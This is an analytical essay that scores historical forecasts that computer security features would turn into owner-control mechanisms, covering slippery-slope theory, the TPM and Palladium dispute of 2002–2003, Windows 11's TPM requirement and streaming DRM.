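# Did security features become control mechanisms? The record of predictions from trusted computing to AI chips

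## What these predictions claim and how they can be scored

Since the late 1990s, makers of computers and phones have built in security features that check or report which software a machine runs. They present these features as protection against viruses, theft and fraud. Critics have often accepted that the features protect users, but objected that they also give control of the machine to whoever decides which software it trusts, and that in time this may not be the person who bought it. The dispute began with personal computers and copy protection, spread to phones, and has reached proposals to put location checks into the chips that run AI.

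A typical warning runs as follows. A laptop maker adds a chip that can detect tampering with the system software, and leaves it off unless the owner wants it. Within some years, the critic says, every laptop will ship with the chip switched on. Banks will turn away machines without it, the off switch will vanish, and the chip will end up enforcing a film studio's copying rules. Warnings of this shape, of which the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson's from 2002 and 2003 are among the best known, are stepwise lock-in predictions: forecasts that a security feature, harmless as first shipped, will grow step by step until it controls its owner. The steps are these:

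1. The feature ships as an option.
2. It is on by default.
3. Services refuse people who lack it.
4. Owners cannot turn it off or choose whom it trusts.
5. It serves a purpose other than its stated security purpose.

The steps need not come in that order. From the day it goes on sale, a games console accepts only software its maker has approved, so the restriction starts at step 4 without ever having been optional. A feature can also gain a second purpose while the device's owner can still switch it off. A warning is a forecast that a later step will come, while an assurance, usually from the maker or a sponsor, is a forecast that it will not.

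### The features in dispute

Most of these features rely on cryptographic signatures. The signer creates a pair of linked numbers, keeps one secret (the private key) and publishes the other (the public key). To sign a file, the signer's software computes a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, and combines that with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. If even one character changes, the check fails. A valid signature shows where a program came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the program is safe. It also doesn't determine whose public keys a device accepts or who can change that list, which is what the dispute is about.

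A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip, or a part of the processor, that stores keys and records which software a computer started with. During start-up, each program computes the hash of the next one and sends it to the TPM before running that program. The TPM combines each new hash with a running value, which depends on all the programs and their order. Only a restart can reset this value. The TPM can also protect a secret, such as the key to an encrypted disk, and release it only when the running value matches an expected one. By itself, the TPM doesn't stop a computer with altered software from starting, but the recorded value will be different. The manufacturer installs a key that identifies the TPM as genuine. The owner can create other keys but cannot read the manufacturer's.

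Remote attestation lets a device present such a record as evidence to a remote service, such as a bank's server. The service sends the device a random number. The device signs its record and that number with a key that never leaves the secure hardware, then returns them with a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches for the key. The random number prevents an old report from being reused. The service alone decides which configurations are acceptable, and it compares the record with that list. The owner can decline to send a report but cannot forge one. An owner who has replaced the system software for good reasons may send an accurate report and still lose access.

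Secure Boot lets a computer load only system software signed with a key it already trusts, whereas the TPM only records what loads. The firmware, the built-in code that runs first, holds the list of trusted keys and a second list of programs that are no longer accepted. On most PCs, the manufacturer installs Microsoft's keys at the factory along with its own. Whether the owner can add a key or switch the check off depends on the settings menu the manufacturer provides.

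Digital rights management (DRM) means technical limits on how a buyer may copy or use films, music, books, software or parts. A seller of films typically encrypts the work and gives the decryption key only to players that obey rules, such as blocking copies, playing the film on only one device, or making it expire after two days. The rights holder or a licensing body controls the keys. But the player needs a key to show the film, so the buyer owns a machine containing a key that the buyer must not be able to extract. DRM protects against the machine's owner, whereas the stated purpose of Secure Boot and the TPM is to protect against thieves and malicious software. Critics have therefore often asked whether security hardware would end up being used for DRM.

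### The argument, premise by premise

A stepwise lock-in prediction usually comes with advice: refuse the first step. That makes it a slippery-slope argument, an argument against a first step on the ground that it makes a bad later step more likely. Logic textbooks tend to file the form under fallacies. The philosopher Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, thinks it can be reasonable, and lists what it has to contain. Applied to the laptop chip, Walton's scheme comes out like this:

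- *Initial premise.* Somebody is considering a first action: buyers are deciding whether to accept an optional chip.
- *Sequential premise.* That action would lead to another, and so on down a line: default use, then refusals by banks, then no off switch.
- *Indeterminacy premise.* Part of the line is a grey zone without exact edges. Nobody can name the month in which the chip stops being a choice.
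- *Control premise.* Until some point in that zone, the buyers can still stop.
- *Loss-of-control premise.* Beyond it they cannot. Once every bank demands the chip, rejecting it means doing without a bank.
- *Catastrophic-outcome premise.* The end of the line is bad enough to avoid.
- *Conclusion.* Buyers should not accept the chip.

Walton adds "drivers", the forces that push the sequence along, such as precedent or public acceptance. Many real arguments give only the starting point and the final outcome. One of Walton's examples is the claim that voluntary identity cards in Britain would end as compulsory ones, which is so brief that Walton is unsure whether it is an argument. Forecasts about devices often leave out the same parts, and spelling out the five steps helps show which links a critic has actually asserted.

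The American law professor Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, uses a much less demanding definition: a slippery slope is any situation in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the probability that *others* will bring about decision B, which you oppose. Walton finds this definition too thin, and it does include many ordinary arguments from bad consequences. But it fits lock-in better, because the people who buy the laptop are not the people who later remove the switch. It also helps answer what the economists Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, call the automaton objection: if the later step is bad, why not decline it when it comes? Volokh replies that the group that accepts A is different from the group that decides on B. The fact that a line could be drawn between A and B does not make the second group likely to draw it there.

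Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar of free speech, supplied much of the vocabulary for slippery slope arguments in 1985. In *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates*, the philosopher Mayo sets out Schauer's account, in which a tolerable "instant case" now makes an intolerable "danger case" more likely later. Objecting to the instant case itself is a different argument, and so is complaining that a rule already covers too much when it passes. Mayo adds that a slippery slope must have stages between the two cases. Schauer thought that people widely exaggerate such claims and, in a passage quoted by the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist, wrote that whoever makes one must "provide the necessary empirical support". That demand is the reason for checking old forecasts, since whether one case leads to another is a question of fact.

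### How a first step raises the odds of the next

Volokh's most useful mechanism is cost, which works even if nobody changes their mind. In an invented example, 20% of voters want no street cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. Suppose 30% of each of the last two groups vote no because of the price. Cameras with face recognition get 42% and fail, while plain cameras get 14% plus 42%, or 56%, and pass. A few years later the cameras are already paid for, and adding face recognition gets the full 60%. Voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped produce the result they liked least. Volokh mentions a remedy, buying cameras that cannot work with face recognition. The parallel with devices is close, because a bank that would never pay to put a chip in every customer's laptop may well demand a report from a chip that is already there.

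An existing rule can also shift attitudes, because people who lack the time to judge a question often take the rule as a sign that its reasons were sound. Volokh conjectures, though he admits this is unproven, that this happens most where few people hold strong views and the subject seems to be one for experts. Cryptographic hardware fits this description fairly well.

How a first step works as precedent depends on how later decision-makers interpret it. Some will take red-light cameras to mean that the state may photograph people breaking traffic law, others that it may film anything in public. Courts also read broader principles into earlier laws. Vermont's supreme court relied partly on earlier statutes about adoption and discrimination when it held that same-sex couples must receive the benefits of marriage. Volokh notes that people had once dismissed as "arrant nonsense" the idea that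 a hate-crime law would lead towards gay marriage, but the forecast proved more accurate than the dismissal.

The first step may also shift political power. If registering a gun is a nuisance, fewer people buy guns, and the bloc that would vote against confiscation shrinks. Likewise, each year that running unapproved software gets harder, fewer people are left who do it and would complain about the next restriction. Only two of the ways gun registration could lead to confiscation seem fairly plausible to Volokh: registration makes confiscation cheaper, and it may give police legal grounds for a search. Confiscation did follow registration in England, New York City and Australia, but Volokh concedes that one cannot be sure registration helped cause it.

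The last lock-in step, step 5, in which a system gains a new purpose, is studied as function creep, the expansion of a system beyond its original purposes. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. In this account, the problem is that a change in kind looks like mere growth, and people use the pejorative label to force a debate that the gradual pace had delayed. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objects that Koops and others treat function creep as an exception when it is normal, since algorithmic systems are easy to repurpose and their operators should be expected to do it. If that is right, step 5 is a safe prediction, and a correct forecast of it deserves less credit than a correct forecast of step 4.

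Psychologists have also tested when people believe such arguments. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, had sixty Cardiff students each rate four short arguments from 0 to 10, on subjects such as identity cards and euthanasia. Ratings rose when the bad outcome looked more probable and when it was worse, much as decision theory recommends. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, traced part of the effect to similarity. The more similar the two ends of the slope are, the more likely people are to put them in one category, and the stronger the argument seems. So a reader will find "the chip that checks for viruses will check for pirated films" more convincing than "the chip will decide whom you may vote for". That may be sensible, since real decision-makers stretch categories in the same way, but these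 experiments measured persuasion, not whether the predicted outcomes occurred.

Across 15 studies, *And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson et al., 2025) found that political conservatives judged slippery-slope arguments more logical than liberals did, including arguments about diets and lateness with no political content. It attributes the difference to reliance on intuition. Because people judge the same arguments differently, how convincing a warning seems is weak evidence of whether it will come true.

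### Five steps at 80%

A common response to a prediction that depends on many steps is to multiply the probabilities of the steps. If each of the five lock-in steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵ = 0.328, or about 33%. The full sequence will probably not happen, even though each step is likely. This calculation is a useful correction to a vivid story.

The product is exact if each 80% is the chance of a step *given that all the earlier ones have happened*. If 80% is the chance of each step taken alone, multiplying is right only when the steps are independent, and they can hardly be independent here, because a company that wants control of its platform pushes for all five. Suppose, for illustration, that such pressure exists with probability 75%, and that each step has a 95% chance with the pressure and a 35% chance without it. Each step taken alone still has an 80% chance,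 but the chance of all five is 0.75 × 0.95⁵ + 0.25 × 0.35⁵, or about 58%. Once the first two steps have happened, the other three have an 82% chance of following, against 51% if the steps were independent, because the early steps are evidence of the pressure.

The Incidental Economist uses this point against slippery-slope arguments. Its example is the fear that a law requiring Americans to buy health insurance would lead to one requiring them to buy broccoli. If both laws ever passed, the blog argues, a shared agenda would have caused both, and the first would not have caused the second. By the same reasoning, a forecast of lock-in may be right while the advice attached to it is useless, because a determined maker would have achieved lock-in without the chip. Critics tend to run the forecast and the advice together. In Volokh's cost mechanism, by contrast, the first step does help cause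 the second. Both explanations can hold at once if the maker already had the motive and the installed chip made it cheap to act on.

Multiplication also gives the wrong answer when it covers only one of several routes to the same outcome. Suppose the route through the chip has a 33% chance of taking away a freedom, and two unrelated developments, perhaps a phone app and a new licensing law, each have a 20% chance of taking away the same freedom. The chance that at least one of the three does so is 1 − (0.67 × 0.8 × 0.8), about 57%. Blocking the chip would lower it to 36%. A critic who predicted the loss but blamed only the chip would be right about the loss more often than about its cause.

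### Rules for scoring

A forecast qualifies for scoring if it has a named author, which may be a company or an organisation, a public date and a checkable claim. The remark that a feature "could" be abused does not qualify, because no later event could refute it. Each forecast is graded at the author's own deadline, if there is one, and again at December 2026. The two grades can differ. For example, an invented forecast that most banks would refuse laptops without a security chip by 2010 would be wrong at its deadline but right in 2026 if most banks had begun refusing them in 2020.

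| Grade | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| Came true | Most banks refuse laptops that lack the chip |
| Partly true | Some banks do, or most do for large payments only |
| Came about by another route | Most banks refuse laptop users, but because they demand a phone app and not because of the chip |
| Did not come true | Banks do not ask about the chip |
| Not yet due | The author's deadline lies after December 2026 |

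Assurances that something won't happen are scored by the same rules as predictions that it will. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* reprints a good example from Volokh. In September 1993 the vice chairwoman of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, defending limits on cigarette machines, said there was no "slippery slope" towards a total ban on smoking in public places. The same commission later banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. The speaker, date and claim are on record, so the assurance can be scored, and it failed. One difference is that "We will never do this" has no deadline, so it can fail on any day but can only be said to have held so far.

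The grades record whether a predicted event happened, not whether it was bad. Rizzo and Whitman mention the objection that slippery-slope arguments favor today's values over tomorrow's. The objection has some force here, because a restriction that alarmed critics in 2002 may suit most phone owners now. They also point out that a warning that persuades people may prevent the event. A grade of "did not come true" can therefore reflect either a bad forecast or a successful protest, and telling them apart requires the history of the case.

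The forecasts are also not a random sample. People still quote the warnings that came true, and companies have little reason to keep old promises on their websites, so a tally of grades describes only the prominent forecasts. The grades are this reference's own judgement, and someone who draws the line between "partly true" and "did not come true" elsewhere will get a different count.

Forecasts that state probabilities can be scored more precisely than with grades. The Brier score, for instance, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so an 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. But critics and makers in these disputes have mostly written "will", "may" and "never" instead of giving the numbers this method needs. Converting those words into percentages twenty years later would score the judgment of whoever converted them.

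## Trusted computing on the PC: the forecasts of 2002 and 2003

The first security feature to attract detailed, dated forecasts of lock-in was a chip for ordinary PCs. The dispute over it began in 1999, when Intel gave each Pentium III processor a unique serial number that software could read. Privacy campaigners objected that websites could use the number to recognise the same machine from site to site, and Intel left it out of later designs. Ross Anderson (2002), in *Trusted Computing Frequently Asked Questions*, called the serial number the first step of a larger plan, in which Intel had meant to build a security monitor into the processor by 2000. Anderson wrote that the outcry made Intel pause and form a consortium to "seek safety in numbers". He cited no document for this, and his only source for Intel's commercial motives was "my spies at Intel".

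That consortium was the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA). It published its first specification in 2000 and relaunched in 2003 as the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), whose leading members included Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD. The chip it specified, the TPM, was available in IBM's ThinkPad laptops from May 2002.

Microsoft's own, more ambitious project began in 1997, when Peter Biddle, a manager who dealt with the makers of DVD drives, started looking for ways to calm Hollywood's fear of digital copying and recruited two company researchers, Paul England and John Manferdelli. Microsoft (2002) presented the result in an interview that July under the code name Palladium, and in January 2003 renamed it Next-Generation Secure Computing Base, or NGSCB. By then the stated purpose was broader. *A Trusted Open Platform*, by England, Lampson and colleagues, described mechanisms that would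 let carefully built software protect itself from everything else on the same machine, including the operating system and the device drivers.

### Five components and one key

In August 2003 Anderson, in version 1.1 of his *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, counted five components in the combined design:

1. A chip on the motherboard. He nicknamed it "Fritz" after Senator Fritz Hollings, who wanted Congress to make such hardware compulsory in consumer electronics.
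2. "Curtained" memory in the processor, which stops one protected program from reading another's data.
3. A small security kernel inside the operating system, which Microsoft called the nexus.
4. A further security kernel inside each protected application.
5. Online servers, run by hardware and software companies, that tie the rest together and supply the rules.

The chip's own job is narrow. It contains registers that no program can write to directly. As Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, explain, a program can only ask the chip to extend a register with a new hash, and the chip then calculates

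new value = hash(old value followed by new hash).

If the register starts at zero and the firmware, the boot loader and the Windows kernel have the hashes a, b and c, the register ends at H(H(H(0, a), b), c), where H is the hash function. "Sealing" a key means tying it to that value.

The other four components turn this into control over a document. For example, a client might send a law firm a protected contract. When the firm's PC starts up, the chip records what it loads. The nexus checks that the hardware and software are on the approved lists, and the word processor loads into curtained memory. The chip then certifies all this to a server, which sends the contract in encrypted form. From then on, the chip releases the key only to that word processor, and only while the PC stays in the approved state. A PC in any other state still starts and opens ordinary files, but it cannot open the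 contract. The software company's server determines what counts as approved, and can attach conditions such as payment or location.

In *Trusted Computing, or the Gatekeeper*, Kursawe and Wolf, two cryptographers at Leuven who were neither campaigners nor vendors, worried most about attestation, because the service requesting it need not reveal the rule it applies and the computer's owner cannot lie to it. They contrast this with German employment law, which allows a job applicant to lie when an employer asks whether she is pregnant, because refusing to answer would give her away.

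### What Anderson forecast

On 26 June 2002, Anderson (2002) told a cryptography mailing list that his *TCPA / Palladium FAQ* was online. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 followed, and the differences between them affect how his predictions should be scored. Version 1.0 describes a chip that controls start-up and checks each program before running it, while version 1.1 describes a passive recorder. In 2002 Anderson also claimed that owners could never make the chip ignore pirated software, even after switching the system off. In 2003 he replaced this claim with an argument about the disadvantages of switching it off.

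Anderson's argument was economic. He cites the finding that a software company is worth roughly what it would cost all its customers to leave. A hypothetical law firm that would have to spend £50,000 on retraining and file conversion to abandon Microsoft Office will accept any price premium below that amount. If a thousand clients' documents are locked to Office, leaving might cost £500,000, and Microsoft can raise the premium. Every maker of a popular program would have the same motive to adopt trusted computing. As more of them adopted it, PC owners would lose more by switching it off, so nobody would need to remove the off switch.

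From this he drew claims that one can check, most of them with dates:

- By 2008, people might find that "the costs of turning TC off are simply intolerable". (TC is his abbreviation for trusted computing.)
- Within five years, a law firm holding protected documents from perhaps a thousand clients would need a signed permission from each of them to move its files from Microsoft Office to a rival.
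- In ten years' time it might be inconvenient to shop online by credit card without a trusted PC, which would be hard on people with Macs or Linux.
- In 2010 "President Clinton" might have two red buttons on her desk, one to launch missiles at China and one to turn off China's PCs. He allowed that this was a slight exaggeration. In the 2002 version the target was Saddam Hussein, whose Windows licences Washington could cancel at the start of a war.
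- In a few years the chip might disappear inside the main processor, where it would be much harder to attack. The 2002 text has "will" where the 2003 text has "may".
- Once most PCs on the market had the system, the General Public License (GPL) would stop working as intended. This is the licence that lets anyone change and redistribute programs such as Linux. People could still edit the code, he argued, but an edited version would lack the paid certificate it needed to open protected files.

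He also made a string of claims about music, films and printer cartridges, which belong to the history of copy protection.

The best-known passage concerns censorship. Its starting point is the blacklist that media players would download so that they could refuse pirated songs. The same list could screen every file that any protected program opened, and Anderson expected its use to grow "a step at a time":

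1. A well-meaning police force gets an order against a file that hardly anyone would defend, such as a pornographic picture of a child or a manual for sabotaging railway signals. Every trusted PC deletes the file, or perhaps reports it.
2. Someone suing for libel or breach of copyright gets a civil court order against a document. He suggested that Scientologists might go after the Fishman Affidavit, a court filing that disclosed some of the church's secret teachings.
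3. A dictator's secret police punish the author of a dissident leaflet by deleting everything she ever wrote on the system, including her tax return and her children's birthday cards. In the West, a court might blacklist a whole machine because somebody had used it to make an illegal picture.

The forecast was that once lawyers, policemen and judges see what they can do, "the trickle will become a flood". This is an unusually complete slippery-slope argument. It has the intermediate stages that Walton asks for and a driver, and it relies on something very like Volokh's cost mechanism, because adding a leaflet to a list that already blocks songs takes almost no extra work. But the whole sequence could begin only if Microsoft shipped the system and the makers of ordinary programs used it.

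### The rebuttal from IBM

David Safford's *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002) replied to the critics that October. Safford worked at IBM Research but wrote in a personal capacity, and he had tested his statements on a machine with the chip, running both Windows and Linux. He defended only the TCPA's chip, and his main complaint was that the critics had conflated it with Microsoft's Palladium and with DRM.

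He was mostly right about the chip. It sits on a slow internal connection, responds to requests and cannot start, stop or inspect a program. The specification contained no list of approved hardware, no list of revoked serial numbers and no certification of software, although Anderson had described all three as part of the design. Within a year Anderson was describing the chip as passive and the lists as part of Microsoft's nexus, though he kept the claim about certificates for Linux.

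Safford also gave assurances that owners could switch the chip off in the start-up settings, decline to load its driver under Linux, or unplug IBM's version from the board. They could disable the built-in key that identifies a particular chip, and he said IBM had never recorded those keys because no customer had asked it to. IBM was preparing to release its Linux code under the GPL. Safford, who thought DRM "stupid", argued that the design had little to offer film studios, because DRM treats the owner as the attacker and the chip had not been hardened against its owner.

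Anderson had said that attackers could break early versions by reading data on the wires between the chip and the processor. In one of his corrections, Safford answered that private keys never leave the chip unencrypted. That is true, but Anderson was referring to sealed disk keys, which have to travel to the processor before anyone can use them. Safford also dismissed the prospect of greater tamper resistance as "pure speculation", though any forecast is speculative.

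Safford and Anderson disagreed less about Palladium. Safford warned that Microsoft held many patents on its hardware changes, had not promised to license them on fair terms, and "could easily block Linux" from using them. The two men were divided over whether to judge the chip alone. Safford compared it to encryption, which he thought people were right not to ban even though terrorists can use it. Anderson saw the chip as one of five parts, with the other four still to come.

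Microsoft gave its own reassurances. *MS white paper says Palladium open, clean, not DRM* (Lettice, 2002) reported on a leaked draft of the company's case, and Microsoft (2003) told hardware makers that the design would protect against malicious software "while preserving Windows' openness". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, obtained government documents about the project through a freedom-of-information request. According to EPIC's *Microsoft Palladium*, the documents described uses for DRM and mentioned unique machine identifiers, which revived the worry about the Pentium III.

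### How Palladium ended

Anderson expected developers' kits in October 2003, and Microsoft did release NGSCB code to developers that autumn, but the later parts of the timetable did not hold. In May 2004, the trade press reported from Microsoft's annual conference for hardware makers that the company was dropping the project. CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage* reports that, according to product manager Mario Juarez, customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their applications for it. Microsoft was turning instead to No Execute, a processor feature that required neither a nexus nor approval from a server. It blocks a common kind of attack by preventing programs from running in marked areas of memory.

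The company denied the story the next day. In eWeek's *Microsoft: Palladium Is Still Alive and Kicking* (2004), Juarez insisted that the project was alive but conceded that his team was reworking it so that existing programs could benefit without a rewrite. A year later, IT World Canada reported that Microsoft had postponed nearly all of it. The next Windows would support the TPM and include "secure startup", a feature to protect the data on a lost laptop. A Microsoft manager called this the first part of the grand plan and said that the rest "may ultimately be implemented over time". The nexus never shipped in a version of Windows.

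Anderson wrote in 2011 on Light Blue Touchpaper, his Cambridge research group's blog, that the initiative "petered out after widespread opposition". Juarez gave a commercial explanation. Both may be partly right, since a software company deciding whether to spend a year on a rewrite would have noticed that the press called the product a tool for Hollywood. But the reason on record is the cost of the rewrite, which points to a weakness in Anderson's forecast. He expected application makers to adopt the technology quickly because lock-in would be profitable, but they would first have had to rewrite their software for customers who did not yet own the hardware.

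Kursawe and Wolf recount that the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) responded to criticism by adding direct anonymous attestation to its chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). This protocol lets a TPM prove that it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is. In the TCG's *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025), Dave Grawrock, who led the writing of the specification, remembers having to win over suspicious governments and dismisses the "fearmongering" of the time as untrue.

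### The chip that remained

Secure startup became BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, which is still the TPM's main job on a PC. BitLocker seals the disk's key to the start-up measurements, so a thief who tampers with the start-up code can't get the key. *TPM 2.0* (Hosking, 2024), a post on a Microsoft blog, also lists protecting sign-in credentials and a service that lets employers check the state of staff computers. Other software makes little use of the chip. *TPMs and the Linux Kernel* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025), the abstract of a talk to kernel developers, describes adoption as "quite low" and attributes this to the difficulty of programming for the TPM. Software companies told Microsoft much the same in 2004.

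The hardware spread anyway. Its designers had aimed to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, and by 2013, according to Osborn and Challener, most business PCs had contained a TPM for a decade. It was usually still a separate chip then. Neowin, in *Microsoft: TPM 2.0 requirement in Windows 11 is a 'non-negotiable' standard*, describes firmware versions as the most popular kind in consumer machines, and some processors now include Pluton, a Microsoft-designed security unit that can act as the TPM. Anderson was right about where the chip would go, though the move took more than ten years instead of "a few years".

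The biggest change came in 2021, when Microsoft announced that Windows 11 would require a TPM. Until then, manufacturers chose whether to fit one and users chose whether to enable it, according to IT Pro's *What is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)*. Microsoft now supports Windows 11 only on PCs with an enabled TPM 2.0. A simple workaround installs the system without one, but Microsoft then does not guarantee updates. Hosking called the rule "non-negotiable" in December 2024, as support for Windows 10 neared its end, although heise online's *Microsoft sticks to system requirements for Windows 11* reports that some editions are exempt.

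Critics immediately repeated the old warning. secret.club (2021), a blog by security researchers, called the rule "one step closer to the lockdown of the PC" and urged readers to look into Pluton. The post contains no specific event or date, so it cannot be scored. The change fits the lock-in steps fairly well. The TPM was an option in 2002 and is now on by default, and Microsoft, which makes the dominant PC operating system, declines to support machines without it. Microsoft says the rule is needed to keep keys and passwords behind a hardware barrier that malicious software cannot cross. Matthew Garrett, a security developer who writes TPM code for a living and likes the chip, doubts that this benefit justifies excluding PCs that could otherwise run the system.

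Microsoft requires a working TPM, but no outside company has to approve the software on a home PC before its owner can open a file. An owner who switches the TPM off in 2026 loses BitLocker's automatic unlocking and Microsoft's support. These are real losses, though for most people well short of "intolerable".

For Linux users, the forecast about the GPL has not come true. Most new PCs now have the chip, which meets Anderson's condition, yet users can run an edited kernel without a certificate. The kernel's TPM driver is under the GPL and lists Safford among its authors. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, has described free tools for managing the chip, as well as kernel code that uses the chip to keep checksums of files. McDowell (2025), in *Don't fear the TPM*, told a Debian audience that the Linux community was warming to TPMs after years of disabling or avoiding them. Manufacturers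 did defeat the licence's purpose on other devices, without using a TPM. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Secure Boot* cites TiVo, whose television recorders had for a decade started only signed software, and games consoles that did the same. TiVo owners could get the source code and change it, but the recorder would not run the changed version. Anderson had noticed the same thing on Sony's PlayStation 2.

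DRM was the use of trusted computing that critics feared most. In 2024 the Free Software Foundation claimed that most big streaming services used the TPM to decrypt films. *The GPU, not the TPM, is the root of hardware DRM* (Garrett, 2025) called this "100% wrong". Hardware DRM on Windows PCs runs in the graphics processor, which decrypts the film and draws it on the screen without giving the operating system access to the pictures. A TPM would be useless for this because it is too slow to decrypt high-definition video as it plays. It also cannot communicate with the graphics processor, so it would have to return the decrypted film to the operating system, where the studios don't want it.

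Safford's assurance has held on the PC. Garrett, writing on social media as mjg59, names one use of attestation that might have made sense: a streaming service could have checked a PC's software before sending a film. He says that none does. When a reader objected that Amazon's video service seemed to need a TPM, since it worked on his Chromebook but not on his Linux machines, Garrett attributed the difference to the stronger copy protection that Google builds into Chromebooks. There is less evidence from other devices, but Laptop Mag's *What is TPM 2.0*, which the TCG carries on its own website, includes the statement that TPMs in set-top boxes enable DRM.

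His assurance about identity has held up less well. The chip's built-in key is in effect a serial number that nobody can forge. According to *Yes for DRM*, a reader's comment on LWN (excors, 2025), the shooting game Valorant uses TPM attestation largely to recognise banned players who open new accounts, though a determined cheat can replace a plug-in TPM with a new one. A comment isn't strong evidence, but if it is accurate, the worry of 1999 has come true on a small scale, for a purpose many players would welcome.

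### Rent, deletion and shut-off without the chip

No court or government is publicly known to have deleted anyone's documents through a TPM in the 24 years since the FAQ appeared. The chip could not do this alone, because it never receives documents and only responds to requests. When people lose files because of a TPM, the files are usually their own. LWN advises anyone who seals data to the chip to plan for motherboard failure.

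Yet some of what Anderson described did happen, through the vendors' servers. He expected people to rent software that would stop working when they stopped paying. Microsoft now sells Office mainly as a subscription, and Word checks the user's account with Microsoft over the internet. If the subscription has lapsed, Word can still open and print documents but not edit them. Anderson also feared that people would lose the use of their files when they stopped paying. That has not happened with Office, because other word processors can read the files.

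The means for this existed when Anderson was writing. His 2003 text mentioned that Windows XP already made people re-register with Microsoft after a large change of hardware. In a later addition to the first version, he described a feature of Windows Server 2003 that could make an email "evaporate" from the recipient's machine after 30 days. He granted that this worked in software and that a patch could defeat it, and he took the weakness as a reason why vendors would want the chip. Many vendors found it easier to keep the account, and often the document, on their own computers, where customers could not patch anything. Customers did not accept every version of this. In a comment on Schneier (2008), *TPM to End Piracy*, a reader recalls that the games company EA planned to have Mass Effect check its key online every few days, and gave way when players objected.

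The censorship sequence has a similar history, but it has stopped early. Large cloud and email companies compare the pictures that people upload with lists of known images of child abuse and report matches to the authorities. That is Anderson's first step, on servers instead of PCs. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would do the comparison on the iPhone, for photos on their way to its cloud service. Critics made almost exactly Anderson's argument, that governments would soon ask Apple to add political images to the list. Apple delayed the plan and dropped it in December 2022. Courts do order websites to take down documents, as they did before 2002, but the later steps have not followed, in which an order applies to files on a person's own computer and then to everything she has written. This doesn't prove that they couldn't have, because the warning helped to stop Apple's plan.

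At least two governments took the sovereignty question behind the red button seriously. China developed its own version of the TPM with its own cryptography, and Dell and Lenovo fitted it to the PCs they sold there, while Russia banned TPMs, according to Osborn and Challener. No state has switched off another's PCs through a TPM. The closest case again involved a vendor's servers. In July 2025 Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, said that Microsoft had cut off its email and data after the European Union placed it under sanctions. Nayara went to court, and the service came back within days. Its PCs kept running throughout, so Anderson's forecast still fails as he made it. But a company that keeps its correspondence with a foreign supplier depends on that supplier's government in much the way he feared.

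### Scores

The warnings in the table come from Anderson and the assurances from Safford. Anderson hedged several of his dated claims with "may" or "if", and a strict reader could refuse to score them. The table includes them because each describes a specific outcome by a specific year, but a miss should count for less against a claim that used "may" than against one that used "will". Safford wrote mostly in the present tense about the chip as it was in 2002, and the table lists those statements as assurances that it would stay that way. The table omits Microsoft's promises about Palladium because the product never shipped, so they can't be tested.

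| Type | Claim | Due | Grade when due | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Switching the system off costs too much to bear | 2008 | Did not come true | Partly true: Microsoft supports Windows 11 only with the TPM on |
| Warning | Law firms need their clients' permission to leave Office | 2008 | Did not come true | Did not come true |
| Warning | One state can switch off another's PCs | 2010 | Did not come true | Did not come true |
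| Warning | Online shopping is awkward without a trusted PC | 2012–13 | Did not come true | Did not come true on PCs |
| Warning | The chip moves into the main processor | "A few years" | Did not come true | Came true |
| Warning | Free-software licences stop working as intended | No date | – | Came about by another route: signed start-up on consoles and television recorders, not on PCs |
| Warning | Rented software stops when the payments do | No date | – | Came about by another route: online accounts |
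| Warning | Machines delete or report a plainly illegal file | No date | – | Came about by another route: cloud companies check uploads |
| Warning | PCs delete documents on civil or political orders | No date | – | Did not come true |
| Assurance | The owner can switch the chip off | No date | – | Partly true: the switch remains, but using it forfeits support for Windows 11 |
| Assurance | The chip does not block programs or check serial numbers | No date | – | Came true so far |
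| Assurance | The chip is not a tool for DRM | No date | – | Came true so far on PCs |
| Assurance | The owner decides whether the chip identifies the machine | No date | – | Partly true: a refusal can cost access to a game |
| Assurance | Linux will get open code for the chip | No date | – | Came true |

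## Copy protection on music, films, books and printer ink

DRM spread without relying on the TPM. As of 2026, it covers streamed films, most commercial e-books and many ink cartridges, but not songs sold as downloads. Critics writing between 1997 and 2013 expected DRM on nearly all of these products, and on web pages too.

### From the server to the screen

A streaming service stores a film as encrypted files, usually with a separate key for each resolution. When a subscriber presses play, the browser or app downloads a file and calls a content decryption module (CDM), a sealed program from a company such as Google, Microsoft or Apple. The CDM sends a signed request to the service's licence server, which checks the account, the country and the device's certificate. If these pass, the server returns a licence containing the film's key, encrypted so that only this CDM can use it, and rules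 such as when a rental ends, for instance 48 hours after it starts. The CDM decrypts the film, and the graphics hardware encrypts the picture again before sending it through the cable to the screen, using High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP). A screen without a valid HDCP key shows a lower-quality picture or none.

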